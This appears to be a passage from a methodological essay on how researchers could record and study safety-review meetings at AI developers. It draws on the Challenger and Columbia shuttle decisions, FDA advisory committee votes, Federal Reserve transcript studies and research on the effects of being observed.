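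One postdoc who couldn't retrace a discovery is enough to disprove the idea that scientists always can. Claims about how often something happens need recordings of many teams, as the research on analogies shows. In that research, 2 percent of the biologists' analogies came from outside their field, compared with 45 percent of the engineers'. The two professions may think differently, but the researchers also defined an outside field differently. Dunbar treated the whole of biology as one field, while the plastics study counted anything outside medical plastics as distant. A researcher with only the biology recordings couldn't have known how much the 2 percent figure depended on the profession or on the definition.

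Dunbar addresses the problem of small samples by testing the same pattern in a controlled experiment. Fugelsang and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether a red pill made patients happy. Participants first read that the pill had a plausible way of working, that it had no plausible way of working, or something neutral. They then saw results from 40 patients. At first, strong results influenced participants less if they had read that the pill had no plausible way of working. This difference shrank as they saw more patients, and by the fortieth it was no longer statistically significant. The biologists had also taken odd results more seriously when the results recurred. The participants had no career or months of work invested in the theory, so the experiment suggests that people can discount surprising evidence even without those pressures, but it can't show how much the pressures add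 in a real laboratory.

Researchers also tend to choose interesting teams. The plastics company had won several design awards, and the study used the subgroup with the most inventive task. The Mars team was widely regarded as exceptionally good. Dunbar approached six world-renowned scientists, and all of them agreed to take part, so refusals did not distort the sample. He picked projects that were starting or about to start, which protects against choosing them with hindsight. Of the four projects in one laboratory, two led to discoveries, one failed and one made little progress. However, the laboratories were still famous for their successes.

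The AI developer most willing to let researchers record its safety reviews may be the one most confident in them. Good reasoning in its meetings would therefore be weak evidence about other companies. Serious problems would be stronger evidence, because companies that refused to be recorded might well have worse problems.

None of these recordings shows whether the decisions were good, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The Mars mission was a great success, but success can depend on luck. According to Paletz and colleagues, Opportunity's team found evidence of water sooner simply because of where the rover had landed. A later study by Paletz, Chan and Schunn, *The dynamics of micro-conflicts and uncertainty in successful and unsuccessful design teams*, addresses the problem by comparing teams with different outcomes.

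That comparison would be harder to make for safety reviews. If a catastrophe is unlikely even after a careless review, a release that causes no catastrophe is little evidence that the reviewers were careful. Individual judgements are easier to check. When reviewers blame an alarming score on a faulty test, someone can fix the test and run it again, much as the biologists did with 154 of their surprising results.

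## Does the talk in a meeting show how the decision was made?

A researcher could record every word of a safety review and still be wrong about why the company released the model. Speakers choose reasons that suit their listeners, and these may not be their own reasons. Whoever has the authority may decide before or after the meeting, or at a more senior level. If nobody objects when asked, the chair may report that everyone agreed, even if some people had doubts they didn't voice.

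Investigators ran into all of these problems after NASA's two fatal space shuttle accidents. In 1986, they had to reconstruct the crucial telephone conference before Challenger's last launch from participants' memories. In 2003, they had transcripts of the meetings in which managers discussed the damage to Columbia.

### The call before Challenger's launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, learned that the next morning's launch would take place in freezing weather. They feared that the cold would harden the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, and make them seal more slowly. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F on any earlier flight.

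That evening, 34 people at Thiokol and two NASA centres discussed the problem by phone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by it, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Its managers then came back on the line and recommended launching.

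The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, based its account of the call on testimony and the charts Thiokol had faxed, and quoted no recording. Witnesses disagreed on points that a recording would probably have settled. In a shorter call earlier that evening, one NASA manager heard Thiokol recommend a delay, while another heard it only raise questions. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission that his company "was directed to reassess all the data". Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break.

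But a recording of the call would have been silent for the half hour in which Thiokol reversed its position, because all three sites had muted their phones. In Utah, the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson tried again to persuade their managers, using photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw it wasn't working. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then made the decision. In Florida, McDonald was arguing with Mulloy about whether the motors were qualified for such cold. In Alabama, Hardy was checking his view of the data with his advisers.

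The managers later explained the reversal in different ways. Mason recalled learning during the break that O-rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out of them, and said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Lund said that Thiokol, which normally had to show that it was safe to fly, had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. He realised only several days later that the two sides had switched roles.

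A coder with a recording of all three rooms could have caught the switch that Lund missed, from asking for proof of safety to asking for proof of danger, by noting which kind of proof people asked for each time. The recording could not have shown whether the test results or NASA's displeasure influenced Mason more.

### When nobody objects

After Thiokol announced its new recommendation, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, invited everyone on the line to respond. Hardy remembered him asking whether anyone disagreed, and Mulloy remembered him asking for further comments, but nobody spoke. At five the next morning, Reinartz told the director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that the issue had been resolved, and the director understood that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous.

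Boisjoly had left the room "feeling badly defeated", and nobody had asked for his vote. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents, lists the reasons Thiokol's engineers gave for not speaking up. Their managers' authority had intimidated them, they were used to handing over an analysis and letting managers decide, and they had no numbers to support further argument. Other engineers had kept quiet earlier in the call because the O-rings weren't their speciality.

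When someone asks the meeting for objections or comments, a coder should record silence as "no response" and use "accept" only for people who say that they accept. The wording of the question also matters, because an engineer who has already argued and lost can have no further comments and still disagree.

### The meetings about Columbia

A large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home after 16 days in orbit. During the flight, NASA's Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, was supposed to meet every day but met only five times.

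On 21 January, the team discussed excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before turning to the foam, according to the transcript that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published. Ham said there was not much anyone could do about a foam strike, so it was "not really a factor during the flight". She was more interested in whether NASA had been right to keep flying after earlier foam losses, a question that affected the next launch.

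Three days later, a flight official told the team that he had assured the crew there were "no concerns". Nobody had yet presented the damage analysis. Don McCormack summarised it some 25 minutes later. He said that the heat shield's tiles might be badly damaged and that the size of the debris and where it had hit were very uncertain, but that the analysis did not predict a burn-through. In the short exchange that followed, nobody asked about the uncertainty, and Ham suggested or repeated four times that the damage would only mean repairs after landing.

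The Board is slightly too harsh in saying that nobody asked any technical questions. Ham asked what McCormack meant by significant tile damage, and learned that a whole tile might be missing. A little later she asked whether they had seen pieces of this size before. The transcript has no answer, because people listening by phone interrupted to say that they couldn't hear, though somebody in the room may have nodded. The Board later found that the strike was larger than any seen before.

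The official minutes of this meeting, which Ham signed, did not mention the foam, so the transcript is far better evidence. A coder could use it to show that the chair kept returning to one conclusion and that the team spent little time on the evidence. The journalist William Harwood analyzed the transcripts for CBS News in *NASA Team Dismissed Foam Strike* and similarly found long discussions of minor temperature problems and landing weight, but surprisingly little about the foam.

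### What the Columbia transcripts leave out

The engineers analysing the strike wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Without photographs, they couldn't tell where the foam had hit or how much damage it had done. On 22 January, between the two meetings, NASA asked the military to prepare to take them, then withdrew the request within 90 minutes.

The Board had to reconstruct this episode from emails, logs and interviews, and describes its version only as likely. Ham phoned several managers to ask whether they had a "requirement" for photographs, and each said no. She did not ask the engineers doing the analysis. Ham later said that she had never received a formal request and that the subject had not come up at any of the team's meetings (Harwood, 2003, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*). If she was right about the meetings, even a complete set of transcripts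 would contain no sign of the most important decision of the flight.

People also heard different reasons for the cancellation. The officer who called the military said NASA had found its own resources. Ham told several colleagues that nobody had a requirement. According to one person's personal notes, she also said they could do nothing about any damage they saw. She worried, too, that turning the shuttle to face the cameras would interrupt experiments. Managers said past photographs had been poor, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out how good new ones would be.

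Some of these reasons may have been real and others convenient, and the first may have changed as the message passed from person to person. A researcher who had recorded only one of these conversations would have heard one fairly sensible explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

Ham's emails are more ambiguous. At the meeting on 21 January, she said she hoped NASA's earlier reasons for flying had been good ones. Later that morning, she wrote to her superior that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". She may have been more candid in private, but she had also received the old charts in between and may have changed her mind after reading them.

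On 24 January, after the tile expert Calvin Schomburg said he saw no danger, Ham remarked that she had heard the same thing "the other day in my office". Schomburg was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, which the foam may have hit. The transcript doesn't show whether Ham asked about the panels in that earlier conversation.

Part of the decision had been made months earlier. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on another flight. Managers formally accepted the risk and let the next shuttle fly before anyone had found the cause. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote most of the Board's chapter on the two accidents. She calls this pattern the "normalization of deviance". Each time a shuttle returned safely with a fault, the fault seemed more normal. By January 2003, anyone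 who called foam a danger was contradicting a review that many of the same people had taken part in. An AI developer's reviewers could be in the same position if they had accepted a similar weakness in the previous model.

### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

Two accidents can't show how often talk and decisions differ. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides something closer to a measurement. For some of the drugs it is considering, it asks committees of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote in public, but the FDA's leaders make the decision.

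C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues published the largest of the recent counts, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023). The other figures below come from Audrey Zhang, a medical student who described her results to BioWorld, and from the investment bank Jefferies, whose count BioSpace reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

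| Period | Sample | How often the FDA departed from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2015 | 376 votes | 22% |
| 2010–2021 | 409 meetings | 12% |
| 2020–2024 | Jefferies' count | 16% |
| 2025 | 7 meetings | 43% (3 decisions) |

The 12 percent figure is calculated from the 88 percent agreement rate in a summary by Wonder (2023). The samples differ too much to show a trend, and the 2025 figure is based on three decisions. In two of them, the FDA approved a drug that its committee had voted against.

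It is also unclear whether the FDA tends to be more or less cautious than its committees when they disagree. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, describes a study in which the FDA was more cautious overall. But Daval and colleagues found that the agency usually followed votes in favour of approval, according to *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023). Approvals against a committee's advice, such as that of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, attract the most attention but are rare. The Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports only six between 2017 and 2022.

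The FDA and its advisers look at much the same data, so they could agree even if the committee had no influence. Some of the agreement could also be chance, as it can be between two coders. If the FDA and a committee each independently favoured three-quarters of drugs, they would agree 62.5 percent of the time. The agreement rate also depends on which drugs the FDA sends to a committee. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, committees had considered 55 percent of the drugs approved in 2010 but only 6 percent of those approved in 2021. If the agency now refers mainly the hard cases, it may disagree with its advisers more often even if it takes their advice as seriously as before.

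Disagreement can also mislead. Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* points out that the FDA sometimes turns a drug down after a negative vote and approves it later. The company may have supplied new data by then, and the committee might have voted differently if it had seen them.

### What the committees' transcripts predicted

David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee used software to analyse the transcripts of 37 meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices. In *Analysis of Social Dynamics on FDA Panels Using Social Networks* (2010), they measured how similar the panel members' language was and linked members who spoke alike. *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, a longer work on the same meetings, presents these links as a map of how information flowed between members.

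Members from similar medical specialities tended to use similar language, and members who used similar language tended to vote the same way. Broniatowski and Magee conclude that votes depend partly on how each speciality trains its members to interpret data.

The language was therefore related to the votes, but this doesn't mean that anything said in the meeting changed a vote. If training shapes both a surgeon's vocabulary and judgement, the two will match even if the surgeon decided before the meeting. The study also concerns panel members' votes, so it can't show whether the discussion affected the FDA.

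### Asking people before they meet

One remedy is to have all participants privately write down their judgement before the meeting and again straight afterwards, before anyone announces the decision. In a safety review, they could estimate the chance that the model has a dangerous capability and say what further evidence they would want. The first answers would show who arrived with doubts, and the recording would show whether they voiced them. The second answers would show who still had doubts after the chair heard no objections.

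At Thiokol, such answers would probably have shown that Lund changed his position during the half-hour break and that Boisjoly never did. They would not have shown which remark changed Lund's mind, and Lund himself might not have known.

Private questions need careful wording. On 27 January 2003, a NASA manager called several engineers into his office and asked whether they all agreed that the foam posed no threat to Columbia's safety. They agreed, but they also knew that most of their colleagues still wanted photographs and had given up asking for them. Rodney Rocha, who had pressed for the photographs, had by then become more comfortable with the analysis. Asking engineers privately about the danger might therefore have drawn reassuring answers too. Asking what evidence was missing would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

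In 2007, the FDA stopped having committee members vote aloud one after another, which let later voters know how earlier ones had voted. Members now vote simultaneously and explain their votes afterwards. A company that copied this would also have to convince its staff that managers would not see who had given which answer. Otherwise, people would write down only what they were willing to say in the meeting.

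### Following an objection to its result

A researcher can also check whether each objection led anybody to change a document, a test or a plan after the meeting. The shuttle inquiries contain enough detail to do this for a few objections.

| Objection | What people did with it | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The cold may stop Challenger's O-rings from sealing | Thiokol's managers overruled it, and Mulloy did not pass it on to the programme manager | None |
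| Rough seas may delay the recovery of Challenger's boosters | Mulloy told the programme manager that night | None; the programme manager chose to go ahead |
| Engineers need photographs of Columbia's wing | NASA withdrew its request, and the engineers left the subject out of their slides | None |
| Ham wrongly believes that the damage analysis is finished | McCormack corrected this at the next meeting | None, but the managers now had the right information |

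The programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, heard about the rough seas because NASA had a written launch criterion for weather in the recovery area. NASA had no criterion for the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy considered the O-rings a matter for his own level and thought it was settled. An AI developer's safety review could have the same weakness. A worry that nobody foresaw when writing the developer's policy may not fit any of its thresholds, and so may lack the obvious route to the chief executive that a threshold provides.

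If an objection leads to no change, people may have ignored it, or someone may have answered it well. A plan may also change for a reason unrelated to the objection. Private judgements would help, because they reveal concerns that people had but never raised. If the company dealt with those just as often as with the ones people raised, the discussion probably made little difference. This comparison is imperfect, since people may be more likely to speak up about their most serious concerns.

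### Recording more than one meeting

On 24 January 2003, the engineers presented their analysis of the foam strike to McCormack at seven in the morning. So many of their colleagues came that some had to stand in the hallway. The engineers showed slides and stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit. They also explained that they had used a mathematical model on a piece of debris they believed to be 640 times larger than any used to test the model. An hour later, McCormack summarised the analysis for Ham's team without slides and covered the uncertainty in one sentence.

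A researcher with a recording of only the eight o'clock meeting might conclude that NASA's engineers weren't very worried, and one with a recording of only the earlier meeting might conclude that NASA's managers understood the doubts. A researcher with both recordings could compare a list of what the engineers had stressed with a list of what reached Ham. The request for photographs would be on neither list, because the engineers had dropped it from their slides at a meeting the day before.

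A researcher studying an AI developer would likewise want to record the separate meetings where staff prepare the evidence, reviewers assess it and somebody decides. These recordings still would not capture phone calls or conversations in somebody's office. The Board used emails and logs to fill many of these gaps, and a researcher could use a company's internal messages in the same way.

### When the group can only advise

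If a researcher had access only to a body that makes recommendations, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the recording would still be good evidence about the group's own work, whatever the chief executive did next. It would show which test results the members discussed, which objections got an answer, and whether the written recommendation left out doubts that members had expressed.

If the company then followed a favourable recommendation, that would be weak evidence that the group had influenced the decision, for the same reason that agreement between the FDA and its committees is weak evidence of the committees' influence. A departure from the recommendation would be more informative because it would show that the group's advice had not been enough, although the chief executive might have seen newer results. The best evidence of influence would be a specific request that the company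 acted on. If the members asked for a test that nobody had planned, and the company postponed the release to run it, the discussion probably changed the outcome.

Without a record of the chief executive's decision, the researcher could not say why the chief executive accepted the remaining risk. If a particular concern never came up in the group, the researcher could not conclude that nobody at the company had raised it. Ham said her team never discussed photographing Columbia's wing, but people elsewhere in NASA had asked for photographs three times.

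## Does being recorded change what people say?

People might raise fewer objections in a safety review meeting if a researcher is filming it. Researchers who film people at work often respond to this concern by reporting that participants soon forgot the camera. That may be true, but most of the evidence for it comes from asking the participants.

### Do people forget the camera?

The claim that people forget the camera sometimes rests on one person's account. In *Feasibility trial of a new digital training package*, a study of empathy training for primary care staff, one practitioner who had filmed consultations said that both sides soon forgot the camera was on. The same practitioner admitted choosing patients who would be open to being filmed. Campbell, Sullivan and Murray (1995) stated flatly that a camera does not alter doctors' behaviour, citing two earlier papers.

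*Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 studies with 2,586 participants. In the pooled survey answers, 48 percent of people had noticed the camera, 19 percent had concerns about it and 15 percent said they had changed their behaviour. The confidence interval for the last figure runs from 8 to 23 percent, and results varied so much across the nine studies behind it that the average is not a reliable estimate for another workplace.

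These figures are self-reports, and a doctor who became slightly more careful on camera might sincerely deny it, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that position affected their choices. Six papers in the review reported that people grew more comfortable over time, but all six relied on survey answers or participants' remarks.

Only a few of the studies measured behaviour directly, and their results conflict. Two studies of hand washing disagreed. Researchers who counted mistakes in putting on protective equipment concluded that the camera made no difference. But *Digital Recording and Documentation of Endoscopic Procedures* reports that seven colonoscopists filmed by Rex and colleagues examined patients more thoroughly when they knew they were being filmed than when they didn't.

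People may react more to knowing what a researcher is measuring than to the camera. Herath and colleagues list a study of eye blinking among those that found no reaction to the camera, yet according to its title, people blinked differently once they knew someone was counting their blinks. Doctors performing a colonoscopy also know that they should be thorough. Staff in a safety review who knew that a coder was counting unanswered objections could easily start answering more of them.

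People can react differently to the same camera. In *Video-based on-ward supervision for final year medical students*, most of the students said they had worked much as usual, though possibly more diligently. Others said they had talked less and kept to important subjects. *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* describes a more serious change. After a physician left the room, a patient and his wife began talking quietly, but then the wife looked at the camera and hushed her husband. The recording shows that the couple stopped talking, but not what they would have said.

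The engineers in the software review study broke their own rule against redesigning in meetings even though they were being filmed, so filming doesn't suppress everything. But breaking a rule about how to run a meeting is minor compared with telling a chief executive that a model is too dangerous to release. Better evidence about high-stakes discussions comes from a committee that was recorded for years before it learned who would read the transcripts.

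### The transcripts that the Federal Reserve kept

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All of them speak at meetings, but only 12 vote at any one time. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, explain that staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members thought the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over them, but only after typing a nearly verbatim transcript, which they kept.

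Most members learned of these copies in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the committee to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. Members could expect the same for future meetings, although the committee didn't formally decide this until 1995. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

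The tape recorder ran both before and after October 1993, but members' beliefs about who would read their words changed. The comparison therefore separates the effect of fearing publication from the effect of having a recorder in the room.

### Did members disagree less?

At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others gave their views, and then the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used a record of whether each member voiced disagreement with the proposal at meetings from 1989 to 1997. They compared meetings before and after the change, allowing for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. Members were less likely to voice disagreement once they knew the public would read what they said.

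Meade and Stasavage used the votes to check whether something else had made members more agreeable after 1993. The committee had always published its votes, so the transcripts should have affected what members said but not how they voted. In Meade and Stasavage's model, the votes didn't change.

The pattern is less clear in the raw counts. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) used the same data in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, but left out 1993 and counted only voting members.

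| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions from voting members | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced disagreement with Greenspan | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Voted against the proposal | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |
| Voiced disagreement, then voted in favour | 27 | 16 |

Votes against Greenspan fell even more steeply than spoken disagreement. Unlike Meade and Stasavage's model, the counts don't adjust for economic conditions, so both results could be right. But part of the fall may have happened because Greenspan became more dominant, not because of the transcripts. Swank and colleagues didn't think monetary policy had become easier to set, because by their measure the committee faced unexpected conditions at eight meetings in the later period and five in the earlier one.

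Coding errors can also change the results. The data came from Meade's *The FOMC* (2005), which first reported that voting members voiced disagreement 28 percent of the time. After two researchers pointed out a mistake, Meade corrected this to 11.8 percent. The corrected figure for members without a vote was 19.3 percent. The rate of official dissent was 7.5 percent, so the corrected data still supported the main conclusion that members disagreed aloud more often than they voted against the chairman.

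### Newcomers prepared more and argued less

Comparing meetings before and after can't separate the effect of the transcripts from that of everything else that changed in the 1990s. The Federal Reserve also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which might have removed short interruptions and made discussion look more formal than it was. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared how much newcomers and veterans changed. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so if members were worried about their careers, newcomers should have changed more.

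In simplified notation, their model is

y = α + δ + ηE + φ(T × E) + ε

Here y is some feature of what one member said at one meeting, such as how many numbers the member cited. α is that member's usual habits, and δ covers anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 afterwards, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The researchers were interested in φ, which measures how much the effect of an extra year's experience changed when members learned about publication.

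For numbers cited in the discussion of the economy, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's use of numbers therefore rose by about 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. The average before the change was 8.3.

Members prepared for that discussion over several weeks. The researchers analysed it separately from the later one about setting interest rates, in which members had to respond to Greenspan. The table shows how much newcomers changed relative to those veterans, as a percentage of the earlier average.

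| Feature of newcomers' talk | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics | −7% | +6% |

In the first discussion, newcomers brought more data and raised subjects their colleagues hadn't. In the second, they gave their views in a few long statements and kept closer to their colleagues' topics. Hansen and colleagues call the first pattern discipline and the second conformity. As a test, they reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. They found almost no effect, so newcomers had probably not been drifting in this direction already.

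The evidence for conformity is weaker than the evidence for preparation. The researchers used software to sort the committee's vocabulary into topics, then identified which topics tended to accompany disagreement. By this indirect measure, newcomers became slightly less likely to dissent. When the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent instead, the effect on newcomers was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The fall in questions does not depend on this inference, and it would worry anyone who wanted reviewers to probe a test result.

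### Is the decision better or worse?

Preparation gives people more to contribute, but conformity stops them from saying it. To see how one effect can outweigh the other, suppose five reviewers have to decide whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. If they all say what they think and the majority decides, the group is right 68 percent of the time.

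Now suppose that being recorded makes the reviewers prepare, so that each would be right 70 percent of the time. If they still speak freely, the group is right 84 percent of the time. If four of them instead go along with whoever speaks first, the group is right only 70 percent of the time, which is still slightly better than when they were badly prepared but spoke freely. If preparation had raised each reviewer only to 65 percent, the group that went along with the first speaker would have done worse than that.

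Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which effect was larger at the Federal Reserve by measuring influence. After 1993, the topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, and especially Greenspan, talked about later. The researchers infer that newcomers were contributing more information overall. That is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if newcomers had become good at guessing what Greenspan cared about. The researchers also concede that newcomers' greater influence does not mean the Federal Reserve set interest rates better.

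*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) addressed the quality of the decisions more directly, using 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008. It also found less disagreement after the change, but estimated that openness made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall and in recessions, though less likely in booms. In the researchers' account, members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their habitual leaning towards high or low rates. The estimate depends heavily on the model because nobody knows for certain which policy was right at each meeting, and the researchers infer the true state of the economy partly from the recommendations they are judging.

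Conformity may do more harm in safety reviews than in rate-setting meetings. Members of the rate-setting committee study much of the same economic data, so a colleague can often make the point that a timid member leaves out. In a safety review, the engineer who ran a biology test may be the only person who knows what was wrong with it, so no colleague could raise the problem if the engineer didn't.

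### Who people are afraid of

Staff who hold back because a stranger is watching need different protection from staff who fear that the recording will reach a newspaper, a manager or a court. A small camera and time to get used to being watched may be enough for the first group. The researcher can also tell staff the general purpose of the study without telling them which remarks the coders will count. Hiding the camera would keep staff from reacting to it, but then they could not consent to being recorded.

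Delaying publication does little to ease people's fear of it, since the Federal Reserve's members changed how they talked even though the transcripts would not be published for five years. Limiting what is published may work better. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of its meeting and mostly reads prepared statements on the second. Hansen and colleagues report that in 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. A safety researcher would mainly want to study the equivalent of the first day, and could do so under an agreement to publish only counts and definitions.

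None of this helps if people fear that their manager will read what they said. The manager is often in the meeting already, but a recording would let them check months later who had objected and how strongly. It would also reach more senior people who weren't there. To prevent this, the researcher would have to keep the recordings outside the company and report results without names. Even that can fail in a small group, where "a biologist objected" may identify one person.

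A lawsuit is harder to guard against, because a researcher's promise of confidentiality does not bind a court. If an engineer says on tape that a model isn't safe and it later harms someone, the injured person's lawyers will want the tape. Some protection has to come from the law. Erasing recordings after coding would not help if someone kept a transcript, as the Federal Reserve's staff did.

Most staff at an AI developer probably worry most about their managers. Managers influence pay, promotion and who works on the next model, and staff saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026. This is a judgement based on what staff have to lose, not a measurement. Members of the rate-setting committee felt similar pressure despite having far more job security. Lawrence Roos, a former regional bank president, said that a young president with a family to feed tends to be "more moderate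 in his opposition to Governors". Executives and company lawyers have more reason to fear a lawsuit, and could pass that fear on by telling staff to watch their words.

### How a study could detect a change

The easiest check is to compare early recordings with later ones. If staff ask more questions and raise more objections as the weeks pass, the first recordings probably understated how much they normally argue. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because staff may never have reacted to being recorded, or they may have got used to the camera but still be guarded because they fear their manager. The researcher should also compare reviews at the same stage of a model's development, since a final review may contain fewer objections for reasons unrelated to recording.

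Comparing recorded meetings with unrecorded ones is more convincing, especially if the researcher chooses at random which to record. Nobody can code talk that wasn't recorded, so the comparison needs a measure available for both kinds of meeting, such as how many extra tests the reviewers requested. Reviewers' private judgements before and after each meeting would also work.

Such an experiment would need roughly 400 opinions in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in disagreement like the one at the Federal Reserve, from 15 to 8 percent. If ten reviewers each give one opinion per meeting, that means 40 recorded meetings and 40 unrecorded ones. In practice it would take more meetings, because opinions from the same ten people aren't independent.

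A researcher could instead record every meeting and vary who hears the recordings. The researcher would tell staff before some meetings that only the researcher would hear the recording, and before others that the company's leadership would hear it too. Both statements would have to be true. If junior staff objected less when leadership would hear the recording, but senior staff didn't, that would be good evidence that fear of superiors was responsible.

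The most damaging reaction would be for people to have their arguments somewhere else. Swank and colleagues think this happened at the Federal Reserve. Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to private discussions beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, later described the governors' Monday meetings, in which the regional presidents did not take part, as more of a real exchange than the committee meeting the next day. Between the two periods, spoken disagreement fell from 17 cases to 5 among voting governors, but only from 31 to 22 among voting presidents.

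This pattern fits a move to private meetings, but Meyer arrived after the change and couldn't compare the two periods first-hand. Another explanation, from Iaryczower and colleagues, is that governors cared more about their reputations. Private meetings also can't explain everything Hansen and colleagues found, because the changes among newcomers were stronger when the researchers left governors out of their analysis.

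A researcher could look for signs of the same shift at an AI developer. Recorded meetings might become shorter, with more prepared statements and fewer questions, while more small meetings appeared on calendars the day before. Coders could count remarks such as "let's discuss this afterwards". With permission, the researcher could also count messages between reviewers without reading them. These counts would miss a conversation over lunch, but the private judgements might reveal it. If reviewers who used to arrive with different estimates of a model's danger began arriving with the same one, they had probably talked beforehand.

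## Who has been allowed to observe AI developers at work?

All of these checks need the company's permission, because an outsider can't count staff messages or collect private judgements. Some academics have had permission to watch people build AI, though not at the companies with the most powerful models. In 2026 those companies began to let outside evaluators in. The evaluators seem to have had access to interviews, documents, data and models, but not to the meetings where staff judge the evidence.

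### Ethnographers among AI developers

Ethnographers study a group by spending weeks or months with its members, watching them work and asking them about what they do. The sociologist Florian Jaton did this in an academic image-processing laboratory and described it in *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021). The computer scientists there wanted a program to pick out the important parts of a photograph. They first had to decide what would count as a correct answer, and Jaton argues that the finished algorithm depended heavily on that choice. People who design a test for dangerous capabilities make a similar choice when they decide what counts as a success.

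*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. It describes how the team turned a broad business aim into something a model could predict. The team kept renegotiating the problem, and its members rarely weighed the ethical differences between versions. Someone who interviewed them after the project might have heard only about the final version.

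The study most like a recording of a safety review took place at a much smaller organisation. From October to December 2023, Wu observed the Belgrade AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports small and developing states in diplomacy. *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024) follows one of the laboratory's projects, a system that transcribes sessions of international conferences, summarises them and answers questions about them through a chatbot. Wu visited Belgrade twice, joined other meetings online, and recorded and transcribed meetings and interviews with the participants' consent. Wu also examined pieces of code and kept notes on what happened separate from notes on what it might mean.

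Wu wanted to improve on ethical audits, which usually start from a list of principles and take place after developers have built the model. At the drug company AstraZeneca, for example, an external auditor turned the principle "fair" into two statements and checked them against interviews and company documents. Wu objects that an auditor who arrives this late can't see which alternatives the developers had for a contested design choice, or what settled it. Scientists' own reports are a poor substitute, because they tend to tidy up how people reached a decision.

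Wu therefore proposes an "ethnographic audit trail", an observer's account of developers' everyday practices, compiled while they are still building the model. It would record which alternatives the developers rejected and why, which is much of what a safety researcher would want from a recorded review.

Unlike in protocol analysis, Wu started without categories so that the observer could write down anything, but the resulting notes are hard to count or to check with a second coder. Wu also selected three episodes to support the argument that developers' values and social relations enter their models, and a reader can't tell how typical those episodes were.

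The Belgrade developers also had less to lose than staff at a frontier company. A poor summary of a conference session does little harm, and nobody is likely to sue over a recording of an engineer admitting that the summaries are poor. Their consent shows that AI developers will sometimes let a researcher record their meetings, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff would.

### Most researchers ask instead of watching

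Interview studies with AI practitioners are more common than ethnographies and cover far more people. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States to study how data problems spread through AI projects.

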